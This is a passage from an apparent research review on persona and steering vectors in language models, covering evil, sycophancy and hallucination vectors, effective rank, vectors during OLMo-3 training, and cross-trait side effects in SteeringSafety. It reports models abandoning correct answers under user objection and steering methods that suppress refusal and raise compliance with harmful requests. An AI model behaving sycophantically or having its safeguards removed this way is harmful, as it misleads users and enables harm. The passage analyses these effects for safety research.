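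The pole closest to a vice is "self-interested", and its vector is among the least effective. Adding it at a strength of +2 raised the trait's score from 7.7 to 20.8 out of 100, whereas adding the careless vector raised the score for carelessness from 2.8 to 96.2. The paper attributes the difference to safety training. The weak effect makes it less clear that the self-interested vector represents the trait, so its cosines with other vectors are harder to interpret.

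In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, the sycophancy vector lay closest to extraversion and had little or no correlation with conscientiousness, openness or emotionality. The paper had suggested that sycophancy might be roughly agreeableness minus conscientiousness, but its data do not support the conscientiousness part.

The correlation between sycophancy and Honesty-Humility is also odd. As psychologists define the trait, people who score low on it flatter others to get what they want, so one would expect a negative correlation. Tone could explain some of these similarities, since extraverted and sycophantic replies are both likely to be enthusiastic. The researchers want more varied language in their examples to keep the vectors from becoming entangled.

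If sycophancy shares the warm tone of extraversion, it should lie towards the friendly end of Geng and colleagues' second component, opposite cruelty. Evil and sycophancy would then point in opposite directions along one of the map's two largest axes, so a positive cosine between them would have to come from something else, such as the instruction to misbehave in both sets of positive prompts.

### Effective rank

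It helps to have a single number for how much a set of vectors overlaps. Stack $K$ vectors as the rows of a matrix and let $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_K$ be its singular values. Each $\sigma_i^2$ is the total squared length of the vectors along the $i$-th of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

If the vectors spread equally over $K$ directions, the effective rank is $K$. If they all lie along one line, it is 1.

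Take three vectors of length 1, with the same cosine $c$ between each pair. Their squared singular values are $1+2c$, $1-c$ and $1-c$, so

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{(1+2c)^2 + 2(1-c)^2} = \frac{3}{1+2c^2}$$

If the vectors for evil, sycophancy and deception all had the same pairwise cosine, their effective rank would be 3 at a cosine of 0, 2.0 at 0.5 and about 1.3 at 0.8. At 0.5, the three vectors would amount to two independent directions by this measure.

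For any $K$ vectors of length 1, the formula becomes

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,\overline{c^2}}$$

where $\overline{c^2}$ is the average squared cosine over all pairs. One can therefore work backwards from an effective rank to the typical size of a cosine. Squaring removes the sign, so opposite vectors count as overlapping.

Geng and colleagues apply the same formula to the variances of the principal components of their 385 vectors and report a value of 5.16. If the vectors were equally long, the typical cosine between two scales would have an absolute value of about 0.44. The average cosine is only 0.003 because positive and negative values cancel. The sign is arbitrary, since swapping "warm–cold" for "cold–warm" reverses it.

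A similar calculation gives a lower limit on the typical cosine between traits in the larger models that Lu and colleagues studied. In Gemma and Qwen, four components account for 70% of the variance among the 240 traits. The effective rank would be highest if those four had equal shares, so it is at most about 4 / 0.7², or 8.2. After the average trait vector is subtracted, the typical cosine between two traits is therefore at least about 0.35 if the vectors are equally long. In Llama, which needs seven components to reach 70%, it is at least about 0.26.

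These values are far above the 0.017 that random directions in Qwen2.5-7B would give, and they are a better standard than chance for judging the vices. By this standard, a cosine of 0.4 between evil and deception would be ordinary for two traits in the same model. The standard is slightly too strict, because about a fifth of the pairs in Geng and colleagues' map belong to groups of near-synonyms. It also applies only to vectors made in a similar way, so it can't be used directly for the mostly small TraitFactory cosines, which are averages over layers for vectors taken from the end of the prompt.

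The effective rank of 5.16 depends mainly on the two largest components, which contribute about 94% of the sum of squares in its denominator, so it does not mean that personality in the model has five dimensions. Reaching 90% of the variance takes 21 components, and a trait such as sycophancy could differ from its neighbours mostly along one of the small ones.

The number of dimensions also depends on which traits are on the list. If a list has ten near-copies of one trait and five of another, and the two traits are perpendicular, the first component will account for two thirds of the variance only because its trait has more names. A quiz with scales for joyful–miserable, sunny–gloomy and grumpy–cheery will have a large component for mood for the same reason.

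### Eight reasoning roles

Vectors for traits other than vices can also overlap. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) used the persona-vector method for eight problem-solving roles: interpreter, analyst, planner, solver, explorer, verifier, monitor and arbiter. The planner, for example, outlines an approach, and the arbiter commits to a final answer. The table gives the average absolute cosine between two roles' vectors and the effective rank of all eight. The last column gives the highest effective rank possible with that average cosine if all eight vectors were equally long.

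| Model | Average cosine, ignoring sign | Effective rank | Highest possible at equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.27 | 3.74 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.48 | 2.83 | 3.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.42 | 2.68 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.55 | 1.85 | 2.6 |

The eight roles thus fill the equivalent of two to four directions. The closest pair is solver and verifier, whose average cosine across the models is 0.75 in absolute value. This is nearly the same as the 0.76 between deception and dishonesty in TraitFactory, even though doing a calculation and checking it are different activities. If neutral roles overlap this much, a low effective rank for a set of vices would not be evidence that the model represents badness in a special way. Such evidence would have to show that the vices overlap more than neutral traits extracted in the same way.

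In every model, the effective rank is lower than the value in the last column, which must be due to uneven cosines, unequal lengths or both. Longer vectors carry more weight in the formula, so two perpendicular vectors have an effective rank of only 1.22 if one is three times as long as the other. Scaling every vector to length 1 first would remove this effect.

Herrmann and colleagues point out that the prompts could also cause the overlap, since all eight vectors come from the same template. A moderate shared component would be enough. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to its role, with all the parts perpendicular to one another and the eight specific parts equally long. The effective rank would be 3.74 if the shared part were about 0.8 times as long as a specific part, and 1.85 if it were about 1.5 times as long.

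Herrmann and colleagues then tested whether the projections carry useful information. They tracked the eight projections through the models' answers to 2,660 multiple-choice questions and trained a classifier to predict from them whether each answer was correct. Its accuracy was between 61% and 81%, depending on the model. But when they replaced the role vectors with eight random ones, the results were generally about as good.

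Random directions can distinguish correct from incorrect answers because even a few of them preserve the rough structure of the activations, which evidently differs between the two. The same comparison with random directions is worth making for vectors that are meant to represent vices. If projections onto a deception vector predict lies, this is evidence that the vector represents deception only if they predict lies better than projections onto random vectors do, and preferably better than projections onto vectors for unrelated traits too.

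The role vectors also described the text poorly. A second language model labelled each paragraph with the role it expressed, and the researchers checked how highly the projections ranked that role. The projections did better than a fixed ranking of the roles by frequency in only two of the four models. A paragraph can express several roles at once, so the test is somewhat biased against the vectors.

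### Dimensions of whole personas

Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, counted dimensions differently. They gave three models about 2,000 personas, three quarters of them short descriptions of people and the rest literary characters, and asked each persona 40 questions. They took the activation at the last token of each answer, subtracted the activation of the same model without a persona, and averaged over the questions to get a single point in activation space for each persona.

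They then estimated the intrinsic dimension of this cloud of points, which is the number of independent ways to move from a point to its neighbours. Two methods gave similar estimates: 20 to 23 for Llama-3.1-8B, 17 to 20 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 15 to 17 for Mistral-7B.

These numbers are compatible with an effective rank of about 5 for trait vectors in the same Qwen model. Intrinsic dimension counts every direction in which the points vary noticeably, whereas effective rank gives more weight to directions with more variance. If points vary in 20 independent directions, with a variance of 100 in one and 1 in each of the others, the intrinsic dimension is 20 but the effective rank is only 1.4. The two studies also measure different things, since a persona combines many traits and a trait vector is meant to isolate one. Together they suggest that a few broad contrasts account for most of the variation,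 but that narrower traits can still differ in other directions.

Xu and colleagues also argue that the personas lie on a curved surface. To test this, they compared a persona with one that behaves much like it and one that behaves very differently, and checked how often two measures of distance between activations put the similar one closer. Straight-line distance was right 61% to 62% of the time, and distance along the estimated surface was right 66% to 68% of the time. The improvement is consistent across the three models, but guessing would be right half the time, so even the better measure predicts similarity of behaviour only loosely.

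If the surface is curved, the direction that makes a persona more deceptive may depend on the starting persona. A single deception vector would then be an average over many starting personas, and so would its cosine with the evil vector. The directions for deception and evil could be nearly the same for a villain but almost perpendicular for the default Assistant.

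## Evil and sycophancy vectors during the training of OLMo-3

All the vectors compared so far come from finished chat models. Developers train these models to avoid both malice and flattery, and that training could itself link the two traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from before this training begins, using OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers also released checkpoints (copies saved during training). They studied 17 checkpoints from pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict the next token in about 6 trillion tokens of text, and the version released after each later stage. They examined evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor, but not hallucination or deception.

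### Extracting traits from a base model

A base model has only been pretrained to continue text and does not reliably follow instructions, so a system prompt telling it to be evil does little. Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead wrote descriptions of a man called Alex. The evil Alex enjoys the pain he causes, and the sycophantic Alex drops any opinion as soon as he senses disagreement. The model receives a description followed by the start of a sentence, such as "If Alex was asked to explain how a computer works", and continues it for up to 64 tokens. The rest of the method is standard.

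The vector for evil therefore separates text about a cruel man from text about a kind one. It does not necessarily make a chat model's own replies malicious, so the researchers also tested the vectors on the finished model.

The descriptions could also create overlaps between traits. In the paper's printed examples, the opposite of the evil Alex is a natural helper, and the opposite of the impolite Alex is warm and patient. The sycophantic Alex is also warm, and his opposite is honest. Suppose the evil vector is $m - w$, the impolite vector is $r - w$ and the sycophancy vector is $w - h$, where $m$, $r$, $w$ and $h$ are perpendicular vectors of equal length representing malice, rudeness, warmth and honesty. The evil and impolite vectors then have a cosine of 0.5 with each other and −0.5 with the sycophancy vector, only because all three include warmth.

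### When the vectors appear

The first two checkpoints, after 4.2 and 8.4 billion tokens, yielded no trait vectors because the continuations were incoherent or did not show the target trait. The third, after 12.6 billion tokens, yielded vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness, which is the basis for the claim that trait vectors form within 0.22% of pretraining. Steering that checkpoint with its own vectors raised the judge's scores, out of 100, by 9.7 points for evil, 12.1 for sycophancy and 16.9 for impoliteness.

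The first humour vector came later, at 21 billion tokens, and had no clear effect. Later humour vectors added at most 9 points during pretraining, while impoliteness vectors added up to 42 and evil vectors up to about 20. Sycophancy vectors also added up to 42 points, but their effect went from 7 to 42 to 22 over three successive checkpoints, so their maximum effect is hard to determine.

The evil and sycophancy vectors first appear at the same point in training, which is weak evidence that the two traits are linked. The method works only once the model can write coherent text that expresses the trait, so the same improvement in the model's writing may have made both vectors detectable. The model could have represented either trait earlier.

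Moskvoretskii and colleagues also steered with random vectors and with vectors made after shuffling the positive and negative labels. These control vectors didn't have much effect, and the real vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times larger. For sycophancy, however, the control vectors lowered the score in 8 of 10 cases. Researchers who steer with one trait and score another need a similar control, because if adding the evil vector makes a model less sycophantic, a random vector of the same length might do so too.

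A trait's early vector has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its final vector. Even so, Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that early vectors steer the finished chat model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The table shows how much the judge's score changed when they added vectors from four pretraining checkpoints to that model.

| Tokens seen when the vector was extracted | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
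|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion | +0.1 | +4.7 | +0.8 | no vector |
| 210 billion | +5.2 | +9.0 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| 3.0 trillion | +4.8 | +11.1 | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| 6.1 trillion (end of pretraining) | +11.3 | +7.1 | +9.6 | +1.2 |

The claim holds much better for sycophancy than for evil. The earliest sycophancy vector has about two thirds of the effect of the one from the end of pretraining, while the earliest evil vector has less than 1% of the effect of its final counterpart. It raises the evil score by 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. The impoliteness vectors have no significant effect on the finished model until the one from 3.0 trillion tokens.

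### Paths in a two-dimensional map

To compare how the traits developed, Moskvoretskii and colleagues plotted the vectors from all the checkpoints in two dimensions using multidimensional scaling, which approximately preserves the distances between them. The four traits are separate from the start, and each follows its own path to a stable endpoint. Sycophancy stays near its starting position. Evil and impolite move in parallel, which the researchers take as a sign that their representations may be intertwined.

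Parallel movement is weaker evidence than a high cosine. If training adds the same change to two vectors, they move in parallel whatever the angle between them. Suppose the vectors start perpendicular with length 1, and the added change has length 0.5 and is perpendicular to both. Their cosine then rises only from 0 to 0.2.

The map also has to distort some distances. Four perpendicular vectors of equal length are all the same distance from each other, but at most three points on a plane can be, so some pair of traits could look closer than it is. The map may also hide movement in the sycophancy vector, which appears still. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.3 are 1.18 apart, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular ones. If the cosine between the early and final sycophancy vectors is as low as 0.3, most of the movement must be in dimensions that the map leaves out.

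In OLMo-3, evil seems to develop more like impoliteness than like sycophancy. The evil and impoliteness vectors follow similar paths during training, which fits the transfer results, since early vectors for both traits have little effect on the finished model and early sycophancy vectors have more.

### Facets of evil and sycophancy

The vectors might change because the model's concept of a trait changes. To test this, Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a language model label the text used to extract the vectors. For evil, they used four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, attacks provoked by a threat to one's ego, harm justified by ideals, and sadism. For sycophancy, they used three categories: validating the user's emotions, avoiding direct criticism, and accepting a false or doubtful premise.

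The mix of facets was fairly stable. Ego and ideals were rare throughout among the evil continuations, and emotional validation was rare among the sycophantic ones. But sadism grew early in training, and indirectness declined. The labelling model agreed perfectly with human annotators on sadism, but the validation set had only six examples of it.

Some facets of evil are closer to sycophancy than others. Someone who harms people as a means to an end may well flatter them first, while a sadist has less reason to. An evil vector that mostly captures instrumental harm might therefore lie closer to the sycophancy vector, although the study does not test this.

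Which facets of evil a vector captures depends partly on the form of the text it was extracted from. Steering with the vector from dialogues produced more harm justified by ideals and very little sadism. Steering with the vector from character descriptions produced more attacks provoked by a threatened ego. Harm as a means to an end was the most common facet for both vectors, and also for the vector from stories.

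The form of the text affected the vectors much more than the choice of judge did. The vectors from the three forms had cosines below 0.5 with each other, while vectors made from the same form with two different judges had a cosine of at least 0.93.

Each vector also worked on the other two forms of text. On the dialogue tests, the story vector added 25.5 points and the dialogue vector added 18.8, but this ranking is uncertain because the dialogue vector did best with the other judge. Vectors with a cosine below 0.5 can still have similar effects on behaviour, so a moderate cosine between the vectors for two different traits does not show that steering with them will produce different behaviour.

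*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a chat model's vector for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the persona the model has been told to adopt, and that these changes affect both steering and detection. The cosine similarity between evil and sycophancy vectors is therefore specific to the form of text and starting persona used to measure it.

### What post-training changes

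OLMo-3-7B-Instruct goes through three stages after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then uses pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the model using rewards for its answers.

The table shows the effect of steering after each training stage. "Own" vectors came from the version being tested, and "base" vectors came from the model at the end of pretraining.

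| Trait | Vector | End of pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | own | +16.5 | +32.3 | +17.2 | +19.4 |
| Evil | base | +16.5 | +24.0 | +12.6 | +11.3 |
| Sycophantic | own | +16.2 | +41.5 | +26.1 | +20.1 |
| Sycophantic | base | +16.2 | +9.8 | +7.7 | +7.1 |
| Impolite | own | +38.1 | +2.5 | +17.8 | +20.6 |
| Impolite | base | +38.1 | +20.0 | +10.3 | +9.6 |
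| Humorous | own | +5.3 | +23.3 | +11.0 | +8.6 |
| Humorous | base | +5.3 | +6.4 | +3.2 | +1.2 |

When each version of the model is tested with its own vectors, supervised fine-tuning weakens only impoliteness, while DPO weakens both evil and sycophancy. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training suppresses the traits mainly at the DPO stage. DPO could be pushing the model away from a direction that evil and sycophancy share, but this result doesn't establish that.

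The base vectors for evil, impoliteness and humour each lose about half their effect at DPO, while the one for sycophancy loses about a fifth. Developers would have no reason to train against humour as a form of malice, so these declines look more like a general weakening of the model's response to steering than the removal of a shared vice.

The result for impoliteness is also ambiguous. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's own impolite vector adds only 2.5 points, but the base vector adds 20 to the same model. Since the base vector can still make the model rude, the model's own vector may be a poor one. The researchers also used a larger steering coefficient for the base vector, 0.75 instead of 0.50, which could explain part of the difference.

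A smaller steering effect does not mean that a trait has become less common. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the same series of models on factual questions that all of them could answer. When the user objected to a correct answer, the model switched to a wrong one 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO, even though the sycophancy vector's effect fell at that stage. Giving in to an objection is only one kind of sycophancy, but a developer who relied on the steering results would have missed this increase.

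Harmful behaviour follows a similar pattern. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. The rate rose at DPO and ended at 3.9%. Complying with a harmful request is different from malice, but the large drop came during supervised fine-tuning, when the evil vector's effect increased.

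By these measures, sycophancy and unsafe answers both *rise* at DPO. That would not show a shared direction either, because the two changes may come from different properties of the same training pairs.

Blank and colleagues identified one such property in OLMo-3's DPO data, where about half of the pairs took the chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%. The pairs contain no obvious examples of sycophancy, and removing the 60,000 that seemed most responsible did not reduce it. The model seems to have learned a diffuse difference between the two Qwen models.

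The effect of DPO therefore depends on its data. In Tülu-3-8B, another open model, sycophancy fell slightly at DPO with the original pairs, but more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models. Swapped pairs would also better test the link with evil. If swapping them lowered sycophancy but left malicious behaviour unchanged, the two could not depend entirely on the same change in the model.

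### The same analysis in Apertus-8B

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the work on Apertus-8B, another open model with public checkpoints. Its earliest checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining, so it cannot confirm that vectors appear as early as 0.22%. The evil and impolite vectors already worked there, and the sycophancy vector first had a clear effect at 630 billion tokens. The traits were again separate on the map, and evil vectors from different forms of text again had cosines below 0.5. Sadism grew during training as it had in OLMo-3, but the decline in indirectness did not recur.

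In the finished chat version of Apertus, vectors from the end of pretraining raised sycophancy by 29.8 points but evil by only 4.5. Some of this gap may come from the steering coefficients, which were 0.5 for sycophancy and 0.3 for evil. With vectors from 420 billion tokens and coefficients of 0.5 and 0.6, the effects were much closer, at 8.5 and 9.2 points. The researchers tuned the coefficients to keep the text coherent, so the finished model may stay coherent only under weaker steering towards evil. They did not test Apertus after each stage of post-training, so the joint fall at DPO has been observed only in OLMo-3.

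## What steering one trait does to the others

Two vectors with low cosine similarity can still have similar effects on behaviour, so measuring behaviour directly is useful. For every pair among 19 traits, Zeng and colleagues steered a model towards both traits at once and scored each. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered a few behaviours and measured how untargeted ones changed.

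### Natural, steerable and intractable traits

Of Zeng and colleagues' 53 traits, 17 are for clinicians, 8 are for primary-school teachers, 9 are for AI agents and 19 are generic. The generic traits include evil, sycophantic and hallucinating. Deception is not a separate trait, but it is part of the definition of evil.

For each trait, the researchers steered Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b at several layers, with strengths from 0 to 2.5, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. They then labelled each trait according to its average score without steering and its average gain at the highest strength.

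| Label | Score without steering | Gain at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less |
| Steerable | below 70 | 10 or more, rising with strength in at least one layer |
| Intractable | below 70 | 10 or less, or no usable vector |

The labels are fairly stable. Moving the first cut-off to 65 or 75 changed none of them, and moving the second to 5 or 15 changed at most 10 per model.

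Most natural traits are ones that developers want. All nine agentic traits, such as resourceful and collaborative, were natural in both models. Steering had its largest effects on exaggerated or undesirable traits. In Qwen3-8B the hallucination vector added 39 points on average, and in gpt-oss-20b the sycophancy vector added 33. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) similarly reports that hallucination, power seeking and sycophancy were among the behaviours where steering improved on prompting the most.

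Of the 19 generic traits, 16 were steerable and 3 natural in Qwen3-8B. In gpt-oss-20b, 7 were steerable, 7 natural and 4 intractable. The standard method produced no vector for the remaining trait, evil, because the model refused. The correlations of evil with sycophancy and hallucination in gpt-oss-20b are therefore unknown rather than zero. The model may still represent evil along a direction that overlaps with those of other traits, since refusals only show how it responds to a prompt.

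### The 171 pairs

The 19 generic traits form 171 pairs. Zeng and colleagues tested them all in Qwen3-8B by adding both vectors at layer 20, the layer where single traits most often responded best, each at the full strength of 2.5. They compared each trait's score in the pair with its highest score when steered alone, and sorted the pairs by these rules:

- In a *constructive* pair, both traits score at least 50 and neither falls by more than 20 points.
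- In a *dominant* pair, one trait scores at least 50 while the other falls by more than 20 points.
- In a *destructive* pair, both traits fall by more than 20 points.

| Pair | Number | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| All pairs | 171 | 64 | 67 | 40 |

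A pair can fit more than one of these rules, or none. If one trait falls from 90 to 65 and the other from 80 to 40, the pair is both dominant and destructive. If one trait falls from 55 to 45 and the other stays at 80, no rule applies. Zeng and colleagues give every pair a single label without explaining how they decided such cases.

The average scores suggest that some constructive pairs don't meet the rule. The two scores in a constructive pair should add up to at least 100, and these sums average 106 over the 64 pairs. Without the three natural pairs, whose sums average 172, the average is 103. For every pair to meet the rule, nearly all the others would need both scores to be only just above 50, including 26 pairs with a trait that scores 70 or more without steering. More likely, the label also covers pairs in which a weak trait stayed weak.

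Evil and sycophantic form one of the 40 destructive pairs. When both vectors were active, each trait was much weaker than when its vector was used alone. Zeng and colleagues do not name an outcome for pairing either trait with hallucinating. All three traits are steerable, so any outcome is possible for those two pairs.

### Why only steerable traits collapse together

All 40 destructive pairs consist of two steerable traits. Zeng and colleagues conclude that natural traits act as anchors, because pairing a natural trait with a steerable one suppresses, at worst, only the steerable one.

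Part of this result follows from the definitions. Suppose a steerable trait scores 10 without steering and 80 with it. If a second vector undoes half the effect, the score falls to 45 and the trait counts as having collapsed. A natural trait might score 85 without steering and 88 with it. Even if the second vector undoes the whole effect, the score falls by only 3 points. For the natural trait to collapse, the second vector would have to push the score well below 85 by suppressing something the model does by default.

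None of the 51 pairs with a natural trait collapsed, which is still some evidence that two vectors at full strength don't simply break the model. If they did, its answers would probably stop being conscientious or agreeable too, and some of these pairs should have collapsed. But all 51 include at least one of the same three natural traits, so they are far from 51 independent tests. One of the three appears to be loquaciousness, which a model could keep while writing long, rambling nonsense.

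The average cosine between the vectors was highest for destructive pairs (0.24), followed by constructive pairs (0.13) and dominant pairs (−0.02). If similar vectors reinforced each other, constructive pairs would have the highest average. Zeng and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity is useful but insufficient for predicting how two traits combine.

Similar vectors may fail in combination because their sum steers too strongly. The sum of two vectors of equal length with cosine $c$ is $\sqrt{2+2c}$ times as long as either one. At a cosine of 0.24 the sum is 57% longer, and at −0.02 it is 40% longer. Zeng and colleagues had already set each vector to the highest strength they tested, so adding a second one pushed the activations further than any single-trait test had. The summed vectors in *ORBIT* have the same problem, although Ghasemi and colleagues kept the text coherent. Zeng and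 colleagues report no coherence scores for the pairs. A fairer test would scale each sum back to the length of a single vector.

This makes the result for evil and sycophantic hard to interpret. The two traits could clash because malice is cold and flattery is warm, which would fit a map with a large component for warmth. However, combining evil with angry was also destructive, and those traits hardly clash in tone. Excessive steering could explain both results.

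### A matrix of cross-trait effects

The pair test also doesn't measure how sycophancy changes when researchers add only the evil vector, which is a simpler experiment. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) uses this single-vector design for five traits of AI agents, including autonomy, tool use, persistence and risk calibration. The researchers steered with one vector at a time and measured its effect on a behavioural proxy for each trait.

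Every trait's vector mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential. The table gives three of the effects in standard deviations.

| Vector | Effect on its own trait | Largest effect on another trait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 (tool use) | 0.94 |
| Persistence | 0.52 | 1.29 (autonomy) | 0.40 |
| Risk calibration | 0.40 | 1.29 (autonomy) | 0.31 |

No vector had a ratio above 1, so each affected at least one other trait at least as much as its own. The paper concludes that all five vectors act on one shared disposition towards agency.

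The vectors still differed in which tools they made the model use. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. The autonomy vector reduced that to 5% and raised the share of calls that ran code from 0% to 48%. The tool-use vector also nearly eliminated questions, but 88% of the resulting calls were web searches. Measuring only how often the model acts without asking would hide this difference. A matrix of this kind for evil, sycophancy, hallucination and deception would also need finer measures, since a general score for bad behaviour could make four different vectors look the same.

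### How SteeringSafety measures entanglement

Siu and colleagues use *entanglement* to mean a change in a behaviour that the intervention did not target. They drew on 18 existing datasets covering refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgments. They ran their main tests on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

If $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y_d'$ is the score after it, the entanglement over $n$ untargeted datasets is

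$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_d (y_d' - y_d)^2}$$

Squaring gives large changes more weight. If one of four scores moves by 20 points and the others stay the same, $E$ is 10 points, the same as if all four had moved by 10. Squaring also removes the sign, so improvements count as entanglement. Siu and colleagues therefore report the harmful share as well, which is the proportion of the squared change that comes from scores getting worse.

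Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered models to reduce hallucination, reduce bias and suppress refusal. Suppressing refusal makes a model comply with harmful requests, and the first version of their benchmark, called *SteeringControl*, described this area as "harmful generation". They used no separate vector for harmfulness, evil, sycophancy or deception. They measured sycophancy only as an outcome, one of four social behaviours along with favouring the developer's own products, posing as human and trying to prolong the conversation.

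The hallucination directions are not persona vectors either, since they come from correct and incorrect answers to the same questions.

The table shows the entanglement in percentage points, averaged over models and methods.

| Behaviour affected | Refusal suppressed | Harmful share | Hallucination reduced | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours, including sycophancy | 12.9 | 99% | 4.2 | 62% |
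| Commonsense morality | 9.7 | 92% | 6.9 | 90% |
| Honesty and factuality | 6.6 | 30% | 3.1 | 61% |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | 72% | target | target |
| Refusal | target | target | 0.8 | 70% |
| Bias | 2.8 | 88% | 2.9 | 83% |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 93% | 1.1 | 91% |

Suppressing refusal changed social behaviours most, and nearly all of the change was for the worse. Sycophancy and attempts to prolong the conversation both increased significantly. The effects on morality and explicit bias ranged from severe in Llama to negligible in Qwen.

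Scores on the honesty tests mostly improved when refusal was suppressed. One of the two tests measures whether the model changes the meaning of an opinion when rewording it. A model that no longer refuses may be less likely to soften objectionable opinions, although Siu and colleagues do not test this explanation. If it is right, the improvement has little to do with lying.

Random variation could account for much of the 4.2-point change in social behaviours when steering reduced hallucination. Each social behaviour has about 110 test prompts. If steering only reworded the answers, and the rewording randomly flipped the judge's verdict on 10% of them, the score would typically move by about $\sqrt{11}/110$, or 3 points. Random flips would also give a harmful share near 50%, and the observed share is 62%. By the same standard, the effect of suppressing refusal is far too large and too one-sided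 to be chance.

### Results by model and method

Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods. DIM and ACE find the difference between the mean activations on two sets of prompts and remove that direction from the model's activations. ACE then restores it to a baseline level. CAA is Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice method. PCA and LAT add a principal component, and LAT does so at several layers.

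To compare steering methods, Siu and colleagues divided each method's effectiveness by its entanglement. Effectiveness is the share of the gap to a perfect score that steering closes, so raising a score from 60% to 70% has an effectiveness of 25%. A negative ratio means the targeted behaviour moved in the wrong direction.

| Method | Refusal, Gemma | Refusal, Llama | Refusal, Qwen | Hallucination, Gemma | Hallucination, Llama | Hallucination, Qwen |
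|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 5.96 | 7.91 | 9.68 | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| CAA | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| DIM | none | 6.70 | 4.62 | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| LAT | −0.73 | −0.29 | 0.31 | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| PCA | −0.25 | 0.54 | 0.20 | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 |

ACE and DIM have high ratios because they suppress refusal well, but their side effects can still be substantial. For example, an effectiveness of 60% and a ratio of 9.7 imply an entanglement of about 6 points.

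Siu and colleagues report that hallucination steering generally had minimal side effects when it succeeded, but success was uncommon. In Gemma, four of the five methods made hallucination worse on average. The best ratio, 1.76, came from PCA in Llama, which reduced hallucination and improved some social behaviours.

The exceptions mostly concern *intrinsic* hallucination, where an answer conflicts with a text the model has been given. Steering against it in Gemma and Llama caused large shifts in implicit bias and political views, with Gemma moving to the left and Llama to the right. The full *SteeringSafety* paper gives a range from 25% to the right to 28% to the left, but its conference abstract gives 21% and 19%, so the size of the political shifts is uncertain. One variant of the intervention also left Llama partly willing to answer harmful requests, more explicitly biased and less moral.

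Steering against one kind of hallucination did not always reduce the other. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against extrinsic hallucination, PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination, but CAA increased it. The side effect depended on how the researchers had found and applied the direction, so a claim that two traits are entangled in a model should include the method used.

### Hallucination vectors and refusal

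In these results, hallucination and refusal seem almost unrelated, with an entanglement of 0.8 points. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found a much stronger link using persona vectors. They fine-tuned three models on examples of hallucination and added the hallucination vector to the activations during training, which is meant to reduce how far the training itself moves the model in that direction. They removed the vector before testing.

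The table compares models trained without the vector to models trained with it at a strength of 3. Attack success is the percentage of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test, that the model carried out.

| Model | Attack success without the vector | Attack success with the vector | Hallucination score with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
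| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

The vector was meant to limit hallucination, but hallucination stayed high, and the vector had a much larger effect on harmful compliance. One possible reason is that the negative examples used to build a hallucination vector are often admissions that the model doesn't know. These resemble refusals, so the vector may partly represent a tendency to answer even when a question has no answer or is dangerous.

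How often the models refused harmful requests before steering can explain why the two studies' results differ. Siu and colleagues' models already complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, so steering could hardly reduce that number. Tang and colleagues' models had lost much of their tendency to refuse during fine-tuning, which left room for a large change.

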